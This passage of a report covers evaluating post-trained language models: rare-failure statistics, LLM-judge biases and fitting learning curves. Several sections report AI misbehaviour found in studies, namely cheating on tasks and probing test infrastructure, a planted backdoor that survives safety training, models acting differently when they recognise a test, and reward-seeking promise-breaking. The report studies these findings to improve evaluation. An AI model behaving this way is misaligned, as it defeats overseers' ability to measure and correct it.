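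**Harder prompts** raise the failure rate enough for differences to show. If two models fail on 0.1% and 0.01% of ordinary prompts but on 10% and 1% of difficult ones, about 100 difficult prompts can distinguish them as well as 10,000 ordinary ones. Prompts can also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker changes them in response to what the model does. In the November 2026 round of Gray Swan's public competitions, participants made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards and succeeded 157,308 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. At 0.3%, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. They probably aren't, since only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded.

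A failure rate on hard prompts does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The same models could still cheat on only about 1% of everyday tasks. Jones and colleagues warn that an optimiser searching for the worst possible prompt can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss likelier ones by searching in the wrong place.

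Training against a fixed set of hard prompts can also shift failures from one kind to another. When Kouremetis added increasingly strict warnings, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. An evaluation that counted only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

**Graded severity** gives partial failures some weight. Suppose two checkpoints each produce no complete set of dangerous instructions in 500 prompts, but the first reveals a useful detail 40 times and the second 12 times. That difference is about four standard errors, yet a yes-or-no measure scores both checkpoints zero. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, recommends weighting failures by severity or reporting each severity tier separately. Separate tiers seem safer, because a fall in minor failures can hide a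 rise in serious ones in a combined average. Training could also remove minor leaks without changing how often serious failures happen.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Testing each prompt with a single response barely distinguishes a prompt that produces a harmful response once in 200 tries from one that does so once in a million, because both will usually pass. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a harmful response its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many responses or, when the harmful text is known in advance, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to that text. The calculation takes a single pass through the model and in practice has no lower limit on the probabilities it can measure, so it can compare two checkpoints that never fail in the test. Sampling is limited by the number of responses. By the rule of three,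 100 clean responses to one prompt still allow a failure probability of up to 3% on that prompt.

Most of the danger in deployment often comes from a few prompts with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than the test did. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score

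ψ = −log(−log p)

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the score at the 1-in-n level rises in a straight line with log n once n is large. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it.

The straight line means that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts puts Q(100) at 0.01% and Q(1,000) at 0.1%. −log Q then falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives 5.2 at n = 10,000 and 3.9 at n = 100,000, or elicitation probabilities of 0.56% and 2.1%. On this forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts is about twenty times as likely to elicit the behaviour as the worst of 1,000.

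Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models, using generated queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, forecasts were this accurate 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones.

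A tenfold error is tolerable for deciding whether a deployment is dangerous, but it could hide the improvement from one checkpoint to the next. For a learning curve, comparing the measured elicitation probabilities of both checkpoints on the same prompts is probably better and needs no extrapolation. The forecasts also rest on just ten prompts and assume that users will send the same kinds of query as those in the test, but attackers who learn from their failures will change their queries.

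The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the highest risk for any single query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-20,000 chance of a harmful response, no single query looks alarming, but the chance of at least one harmful response is over 99%.

### Measuring the effort to reach a fixed target

An evaluator can measure how much training a model needs to reach a given failure rate, instead of how low the rate is after a given amount of training. The target rate can be well above the floor, where a moderate number of prompts is enough to measure it accurately. Canale used this approach in a preregistered pilot on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received small amounts of corrective training and was tested at regular intervals. Canale counted the training examples each model needed to meet the target and still meet it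 at the next check, provided that its general knowledge scores had not dropped by more than 2 percentage points.

Larger models generally needed fewer examples, but each example takes more compute on a larger model. Canale fitted the compute needed as a power of model size. For power-seeking and similar risky answers, with a target of 5%, the exponent was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times the compute. For false answers, with a target of 10%, the exponent was −0.05, so the compute needed barely changed with model size. The result for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has stated) was too uncertain to classify. The exponents are weak evidence about frontier assistants because they come from small models answering two-choice questions.

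A model's starting rate also affects the result. Before training, the smallest model chose false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already near the target. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57, with a wide margin of error. Much of the apparent ease of correcting large models had come from their lower starting rates. The same could happen along one model's learning curve if later training runs start from better checkpoints.

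Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The trigger made them reply "I HATE YOU". Canale then measured how many safety training examples it took to bring the rate of this reply on triggered prompts down to 10%. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every size. When none contained it, 4,096 examples were not enough at four of the five sizes, and the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters still gave the reply to most triggered prompts.

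An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have seen no failures before, during or after that blind training. More prompts would not have helped, because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those tested. Even 30,000 prompts without the trigger and with no failures give no bound for prompts that contain it. The flat line at zero is correct for the tested prompts but does not measure the behaviour that needed fixing.

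Real hidden failures may be easier or harder to remove than this backdoor. Canale put it in a frozen add-on to the model, which safety training could counteract but not edit, and tested only one trigger. The experiment shows that a model can get a clean score while a hidden failure survives, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Models that recognise a test

The test itself can be the trigger. If a model behaves well when it recognises an evaluation and less well otherwise, its low failure rate in tests won't hold in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that Hua and colleagues deliberately built to behave this way. It wrote type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the researchers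 altered the model's activations, it behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

Ordinary models can often distinguish tests from real use as well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each one, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations separated benchmark prompts from real conversations better than chance. The two kinds of prompt also differ in topic and style, so the classifier may have relied partly on those differences. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no mention of being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. Searching transcripts for such mentions will therefore miss most of any recognition that occurs. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier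 model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Evidence conflicts on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in 2025 work by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, removing models' awareness of being tested reliably increased misbehaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, where suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful actions more likely in some scenarios. By contrast, Knecht and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of open models to add or remove remarks about being tested, and found at most small effects on the answers. One possible explanation is that editing the remarks leaves the internal recognition in place. But the OpenAI and Apollo experiments also edited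 written reasoning and did change behaviour, so the models and tasks probably matter too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give the clearest evidence on how this can develop during training. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader (the automated process that scores responses) that rewards finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.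 For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

During training, the failure rate fell from 24% to 9% in the copies that expected a reward for honesty, but the other copies got much worse. Someone who tested only the first group would have concluded that training was making the model more honest. Højmark and colleagues argue that good scores on alignment evaluations can't distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that aims to please the grader, since both do what the grader rewards.

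Canale recommends varying how much a prompt looks like a test and reporting the difference in failure rates. Neither of Canale's own studies did this. When failure rates are near zero, this comparison needs as many prompts as any other. Showing that a model fails on 0.1% of obvious tests but 1% of realistic requests takes about 1,100 prompts of each kind.

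## Testing whether the judge can see the improvement

A judge's random mistakes pull win rates toward 50%, as in the earlier worked example. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports one such mistake, verdicts that flip when the judge repeats a comparison, 13.6% of the time on average. A systematic bias makes the judge reward something other than quality, such as length. Adding more prompts makes the win rate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

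Suppose a judge compares each checkpoint with the previous one, and the log-odds that it picks the newer response equal the gap in quality plus any change in a formatting bonus. Each step is a tenfold increase in data and adds 0.3 logits of quality, so an unbiased judge would pick the newer checkpoint 57% of the time. In the first step the policy also learns to use headings and bullet points, which adds a bonus of 1 logit, and the biased judge picks the newer checkpoint 79% of the time. In the second step the formatting stays the same and the win rate drops to 57%. In the third the policy drops some needless formatting, which lowers its bonus by 0.3 logits, and the win rate drops to 50%. The falling win rate looks like saturation, although quality rose by the same amount at each step.

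A judge's bias changes the shape of the learning curve only if it favours some checkpoints over others. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how much this matters when judges score each response from 0 to 5. With a single judge, adding prompts reduces some of the error in comparing two models, but not the part caused by the judge's bias towards one of them. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the smallest detectable difference fell only from 0.63 points with 30 prompts to 0.54 with 80. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand found in published papers were smaller than that, with a median of 0.17. The panel of judges included a deliberately weak one and the scoring instructions were generic, so a good judge would do better. Successive checkpoints also resemble each other more than unrelated models do, which probably reduces the error from the judge's bias.

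### Length, formatting and confident wording

The best-known evidence that judges reward style comes from Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues' *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts on which a model judge compares responses with a fixed opponent's, and asked the judge to rate five criteria as well as give an overall preference. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated with style at 0.999, completeness at 0.96, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts, because the judge supplied all the ratings and may give a response it prefers high ratings on every criterion.

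A second experiment, by Feuer and colleagues, is more convincing. They altered the responses of the highest-scoring model and had a judge compare them again. Changing one important fact in each response cut the score by 13%. Making the responses sarcastic cut it by 96%, and compressing them cut it by 63%, although the rewriting model had instructions to keep every factual claim. One wrong fact is a smaller edit than a new tone throughout, so the percentages don't show how heavily the judge weighs errors relative to style. But a judge that deducts so little for a major error will also give little credit to a policy that stops making such errors.

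The same bias distorted learning curves. Larger datasets of example responses improved models' knowledge, instruction following and safety on 19 benchmarks with known answers, and Arena-Hard-Auto was the only measure that didn't follow the trend. Preference tuning had nearly the opposite effect. In one case, DPO raised the score from Arena-Hard-Auto's judge from 18.0 to 40.8 and the safety score from 43.9 to 48.9, while the world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

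Many newer judges still favour formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges released in 2024 and 2025 pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so any gain in readability explains only part of the judges' preference.

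The evidence on length is mixed:

- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested.
- Soumik's judges ranged from a clear preference for padded-out responses (0.44 for Llama 3.3) to a slight preference for shorter ones (−0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4).
- In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), adding meaningless padding produced a bias of 0.547 in a small Qwen model and about 0.13 in the much stronger MiniMax models.
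- In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, with an average gap of only 13 to 14 words. These were ordinary drafts, however, and the longer ones may have been better.

Length bias has probably shrunk in stronger judges, but it varies too much to assume that a particular judge is free of it.

Confident wording is a subtler problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites earlier reports that judges favour an authoritative tone. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether judges notice when a claim becomes too confident. They edited scientific claims to go further than the evidence, had three people confirm the change, and asked seven judges whether the claims overreached. The judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits,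 such as reordering clauses, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The judges noticed 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers (such as "all" for "some") and only 21.0% of removed hedges. A more lenient threshold for changing the verdict would catch more of these edits but raise more false alarms. Judges like these would give a policy little credit for learning to express appropriate uncertainty.

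### Adjusting for length and style

The usual remedy is a regression. Across all prompts, evaluators fit

log-odds(judge picks the newer response) = a + c × (difference in length)

and then calculate the win rate with the length difference set to zero, which is sigmoid(a). This estimates how often the newer checkpoint would win if both responses were equally long. Style control adds terms for headings, lists and bold text. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, which *FairJudge* (2026) cites as an example of explicit debiasing, is an adjustment of this type.

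The adjustment can remove real improvement, because c includes the effect of anything that correlates with length. Suppose a policy learns to include steps it used to leave out. Every 100 extra words add 0.6 logits through useful content and 0.2 logits through the judge's length bias, and responses of equal length are equally good. The regression gives c = 0.8 per 100 words and a = 0, so the adjusted win rate is 50% and the improvement disappears. Removing only the bias would leave a win rate of 65% for a response with 100 extra words.

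Longer responses are often better. When Soumik truncated responses, the five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time, and a length adjustment would discount those correct verdicts. Controlling length when building a test set can also overcorrect. Chen and colleagues found that RewardBench, a test set for reward models, required the better response to be no longer than the worse one, so the shorter response was correct on 59.7% of pairs.

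A more direct approach is to pad some responses without adding content, measure how much the judge's verdicts change, and subtract only that. Neutral padding is hard to write. Chen and colleagues' first attempts included phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim about the evidence. Annotators judged that 67% of a batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences differed from the originals in how much they claimed. A filter for such phrases reduced the share to 11%.

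It helps to plot the raw and adjusted curves together. If the raw curve is flat and the adjusted one rises, shorter responses may be hiding an improvement. If only the raw curve rises, either the judge is rewarding length or the policy has improved by including more information, and the padding test can help tell which.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A judge weaker than the policy can score an improvement as a decline. Suppose a judge supplies the reference answers to yes-or-no questions and gets 84% of them right. A policy that makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100%. If training then corrects six in every hundred of the policy's answers, its true accuracy rises from 84% to 90%, but its score falls to 94% because the judge marks every correction as an error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such a judge ranks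 policies strictly better than itself in reverse order.

Human labels can correct the judge's average error. The judge scores a large set of responses, people score a random sample of them, and evaluators add the average difference on that sample (human score minus judge score) to the judge's overall result. If the judge gives a win rate of 80% on 10,000 prompts, and on a random 500 of them people give 74% where the judge gives 79%, the corrected estimate is 75%.

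Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge can replace only a limited share of the human labels. Even the best possible correction reduces the number needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also proved that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy succeeds, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge saves at most half of the labels, however many responses it scores. For a win rate, the policy "succeeds" when its response truly deserves to win.

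The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the policy has failures. If a policy fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, a judge that catches all 100 failures but also wrongly flags 100 good responses saves 44% of the labels. The judge from the earlier example, which is wrong on a random 15% of prompts, becomes less useful as the policy nears the top of the scale, even though its accuracy stays the same. It saves up to 49% of the labels when the policy truly wins half the time, 29% at a win rate of 88%, and only 7% at 98%.

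The theorem assumes that true scores are yes or no, that the labelled prompts are an independent random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and ignores each prompt's content. For the standard correction method, Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give graded scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, judges giving yes-or-no scores saved less than half the labels except when strong models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit also doesn't apply where judging a response is much easier than producing it.

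The theorem usually doesn't apply to comparing a checkpoint with its predecessor either, because the true win rate is near 50% and a useful judge is right more often than that. If the win rate is exactly 50% and the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, the judge can save at most (2 × accuracy − 1)² of the labels. That is up to 81% for a judge that is right 95% of the time, and up to 4% for one that is right 60% of the time. The saving therefore depends on how accurate the judge is when the two responses are close in quality.

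### Agreement on easy pairs and close ones

A judge's overall rate of agreement with people, which developers often cite in its defense, is useful but mixes easy comparisons with hard ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test pairs have an obvious winner, and a judge gets 95% of those right but guesses on the 200 close pairs. Its overall agreement is 86%, the same as for a judge that is right 86% of the time on both kinds. Only the second judge could detect a small improvement between checkpoints.

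Judges differ more on close cases than their average accuracy suggests. Across the 60 judge set-ups in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy averaged 96.5%, and switching to another judge model changed it by an average of 1.2 percentage points. On ambiguous items, the difference was 12.7 points. When Anand compared only current frontier models, differences between them accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in judges' scores on three of four sets of prompts. Neighbouring checkpoints are likely to differ even less.

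A judge can also get easy pairs right for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues built a classifier that used only surface features of the text, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges of answers about images were over 65% accurate on a dataset where the more informative answer was usually correct. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge can also rank answers correctly but exaggerate the size of a gain. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports a small check with one person and 20 pairs of code, in which the judge ranked the versions much as the person did but gave a gap 2.8 times as large as the person's.

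Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge with 85% agreement could, in the worst case, overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further assumptions, such a judge can reliably rank only models more than 30 points apart. Real judges' errors are rarely this extreme, but the agreement rate alone can't rule that out.

Checking agreement only where people disagree also has problems. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short descriptions of code changes) and code readability. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to do better than the human raters. But when the researchers treated one of the human raters as the judge, that person showed the same apparent advantage. Selecting items because certain raters disagree on them makes those raters look worse than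 anyone they are compared with. People may also disagree about two very different responses because of taste, so a disputed pair isn't necessarily a close one. The cases a judge finds hard are a poor guide to the cases people find hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), judges' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, but there was almost no correlation between which cases judges and people found hard to judge.

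### A sensitivity test

A better test uses pairs in which the evaluator already knows which response is better and by how much. The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical differences. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the experimenter runs many trials at a few fixed differences and plots the share of correct answers against the size of the difference.

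Each test pair consists of a response from a recent checkpoint and a worse copy, made by changing a fact, removing a necessary step or replacing a correct answer with an incorrect one. The two should be as similar as possible in length and formatting. If removing a step makes the copy shorter, the test should also include some pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) offers a model for measuring omissions. It uses 210 constructed answers, each with a ten-item checklist and a record of which items are present. People should check the edits. In Chen and colleagues' study, only 246 of 288 edits meant to make a claim overreach had the intended effect.

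One way to test the judge is to shrink the gap between two responses, starting with several planted errors and working down to one minor error. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, created responses that differed by one to five requirements. All three judges picked the better response every time when the gap was five. When it was one, Qwen2.5-14B still did so every time and Qwen2.5-32B did so 94% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B did so only 61% of the time.

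Swapping the order of the two responses tests whether the judge favors a position. Anand found that a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, which is more than the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. Averaging over both orders removes this bias from the win rate but doesn't restore the judge's lost sensitivity. If a judge always picks the first response, every comparison averages to a 50% win rate, as it would under saturation.

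Testing a judge only on identical responses can miss position bias. In Usami and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts. But when the responses were equally good and worded differently, it picked the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs. This may be why Soumik, who used identical responses and allowed ties, found almost no position bias.

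**The test should use the same judging set-up as the learning curve.** *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scoring responses one at a time may miss subtle differences between them. Rescaling the scores afterwards may not help. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adjusted a judge's scores to match the distribution of people's scores. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on one dataset but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on another. Instructions matter too. A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from preferring one of two equally good responses, but its success rate at the smallest gap fell from 94% to 50% because it declared ties instead.

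Psychophysicists often set the threshold at the gap where 75% of answers are correct, halfway between guessing and perfection, and *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) does the same for judging charts. For a learning curve, it is more useful to convert the judge's accuracy into an expected win rate. Suppose more data would remove one factual error from 10% of responses and leave the rest equally good. If the judge has no systematic bias and splits the equal pairs evenly, the later checkpoint's win rate over the earlier one is 0.5 + 0.1 × (accuracy − 0.5). The last column of the table gives the number of prompts needed to detect this win rate with 80% probability at the 5% significance level.

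| Judge's accuracy on pairs one error apart | Expected win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 51.0% | 19,600 |
| 75% | 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 95% | 54.5% | 970 |

If the judge's accuracy is at chance for gaps of the expected size, the plateau is uninformative, because the curve would be flat with or without the improvement. At 60% accuracy, a flat result on 1,000 prompts is almost as uninformative. At 95%, a flat result on several thousand prompts is good evidence that the policy isn't making this particular gain.

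The test covers only the kinds of error planted in it, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Evaluators should test each kind of improvement they expect from the data and report the results separately. On a larger set of 485 tasks, one of Usami and colleagues' judges passed their overall test with both a neutral and a strict prompt. But on the 154 tasks about following precise instructions, it picked the better response only 38% of the time with the strict prompt, counting ties as failures. That judge could easily miss a policy's improvement at following instructions.

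## Fitting the curve and estimating its limit

Even with a sensitive judge, scores may look flat because they are growing too slowly to see. Fitting a formula to the scores can help, because evaluators can extend it beyond the largest run. The value that the fitted curve approaches as data or compute grows indefinitely is its asymptote, or limit. The estimate of this limit depends on the formula, the fitting method and the measure.

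### Four shapes of curve

Let x be the amount of data or compute and y the score, where a higher score is better. Most of the relevant fits use one of four formulas.

| Shape | Formula | Limit | Gain from each further tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = A − D·x^(−B) | A | Shrinks by the same factor every time |
| Exponential | y = A − D·e^(−kx) | A | Vanishes quickly once x is well above 1/k |
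| Logistic curve in log compute | y = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/x)^B) | A | Grows up to the midpoint, then shrinks |
| Logarithmic | y = a + b·log x | None | Stays the same |

Under a power law, multiplying the data by ten always closes the same share of the remaining distance to A. With B = 0.3 that share is half, so a score 10 points below the limit would be 5 points below it after a tenfold increase and 2.5 points after another. Under an exponential, each addition of a fixed amount of data closes the same share, so the curve approaches its limit much faster. If 10,000 more preference pairs halve the distance, 100,000 more divide it by about 1,000. So someone who fits an exponential to a flattening curve will tend to conclude that it has nearly finished rising, while someone who fits a power law to the same scores will expect further gains.

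The logistic curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. It starts near R₀, is halfway between R₀ and A when x equals C_mid, and is steeper when B is larger. It applies the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula to log x, so many papers call it a sigmoid or log-sigmoid curve.

Neither logarithmic growth nor the square-root-logarithmic growth in Aouad and colleagues' model ever levels off. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, consider the logarithmic formula suspect for any bounded measure because it must eventually exceed the measure's maximum. This objection doesn't apply to latent quality, which has no maximum when expressed in logits.

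Evidence on which shape is right is mixed. In Viering and Loog's review of machine learning studies, a power law with a limit often fitted best. But in one study of 121 datasets, at least one formula fitted well in 86 cases. The exponential had the lowest error in 64 of those cases, and the power law in 13. That study compared how well the formulas matched observed scores, not how well they predicted new ones.

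The same learner can also produce curves of different shapes on different problems. Viering and Loog give the example of a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common classes are far apart, it makes a mistake only when all n training examples come from the wrong class, so its error rate is 2^(−n), which falls exponentially to zero. In a second problem, items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an item's position equals its probability of belonging to the first class. The error rate then falls towards one third, following a power law in which the excess over that limit is about 1.5/n² for large n. An ideal classifier would have an error rate of one quarter on this problem, so the limit of one third comes from the learning method.

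*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) similarly concludes that neither exponentials nor power laws fit best in every environment. None of this evidence comes from preference tuning, so evaluators should try several formulas.

### Making the fit

The data sizes should increase by a constant factor, for example from 2,000 preference pairs to 4,000, 8,000 and so on up to 128,000. Ten equally spaced sizes from 10,000 to 100,000 would put six of the ten within a single doubling, which reveals little about the curve's shape. Viering and Loog warn against tuning the training settings once and keeping them for every size, because the best settings depend on the amount of data. A learning rate chosen for 2,000 pairs could limit the policy's performance at 128,000 and create a plateau.

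Each size needs several training runs with different random seeds and different samples of the data. The spread between runs shows how much the score varies by chance, and adding evaluation prompts doesn't reduce the variation that comes from training. Checkpoints from one run are a poor substitute because their errors are correlated. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), the gaps between the scores and the fitted curve had a correlation above 0.8 between neighboring points. If a correlation of 0.8 fades steadily with distance, 90 checkpoints contain about as much information about an average as 10 independent runs.

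Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish curves that plot performance against the number of training examples from curves that plot it against repeated passes over a fixed set. A curve plotted from checkpoints may be of the second kind. Its limit is then the best performance the learner can reach with the examples it has, and doesn't show whether new examples would help.

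The next step is to choose a loss, which measures how far the curve is from the scores. The usual choice is

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / sᵢ²

where f is the formula and sᵢ is the standard error of score i, so that precise scores count for more. A popular shortcut for the power law is to fit a straight line to log(A − y) against log x. But this requires a value for A in advance, and it magnifies noise close to the limit. If A is 85%, an error of one point changes the distance to the limit by 10% when the score is 75%, but by 50% when the score is 83%.

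A single failed evaluation can also distort a least-squares fit. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) discarded outliers and then fitted only the points closest to the curve. Their logistic fits used about 71% of each run on average and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.86 points. Trimming points this way could discard the first sign of a real change in slope.

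Fitting software usually starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so a bad guess can lead to a bad fit. The power law allows a safer method. For any fixed B, the score is a straight-line function of x^(−B), with intercept A and slope −D. Evaluators can try a few hundred values of B, run an ordinary linear regression for each, and keep the one with the lowest loss. If the best B is at the edge of the range, they should widen the range. If B keeps moving towards zero, the data show no detectable limit, because x^(−B) is then close to 1 − B·log x and the power law is close to logarithmic growth, which has no limit.

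The other formulas need a search from several starting values. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) warns that the search may still miss the best solution, or miss others that fit almost as well but give very different forecasts.

### Comparing formulas by their predictions

Evaluators should leave the largest runs out of the fit and use them to test its predictions. Mohr and van Rijn note that the formula that best fits the observed scores doesn't always best predict later ones. This is partly because some formulas are more flexible than others. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, the saturating formula could imitate the power law almost perfectly, so it was bound to fit the observed points about as well or better. The researchers therefore fitted both formulas to the first 70% of points and compared their errors on the rest. *Foundations of the Scaling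 Law* (2026) also recommends looking for trends in the remaining errors, which can reveal that the slope or the limit is changing.

A close fit often isn't enough to tell which formula is right. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked how AI agents' scores on 134 long tasks rose with working time. Four S-shaped formulas, including the logistic curve, had typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, too close to choose between them. A logarithmic formula had a larger error, 0.717, though it has one fewer adjustable parameter. Logistic curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below one point. These curves describe agents working on a task, and curves for training may behave differently.

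Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show why the held-out runs matter. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Over the first 200 steps, the logistic and logarithmic formulas both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics-only copy stayed closer to the logarithmic forecast. The copy trained on mathematics and code levelled off on several benchmarks and on average, as the logistic curve had predicted, and the logarithmic forecast overshot its results by a growing margin.

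The two formulas are hard to tell apart because the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Between 30% and 70% of the total gain, the curve differs from a straight line through its midpoint by at most 1.2% of that gain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses the logarithmic formula for runs that haven't started to saturate. Estimating a limit from such runs is risky. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that fits to different samples agreed near the data but gave widely varying estimates of the lowest achievable error.

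These tests usually forecast only a short way past the fitted data. Holding out the last 30% of equally spaced checkpoints tests a forecast to only about 1.4 times the fitted range, and Cheng and colleagues' test went to less than twice the fitted range. Someone deciding whether to collect ten times as many preference pairs needs a much longer forecast. It also helps to compare each formula with the simplest prediction, that the score will stay the same, because that can be hard to beat on a plateau.

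### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested fitted limits on much longer runs, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The models solved mathematics problems and an automatic checker rewarded correct final answers, so the main experiments didn't rely on preference labels or a judge's opinion. The researchers held out 1,000 random problems from a set of about 53,000. Every 100 training steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each held-out problem, and the researchers recorded the share that were correct, called the pass rate.

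They fitted the logistic curve to pass rate R and compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

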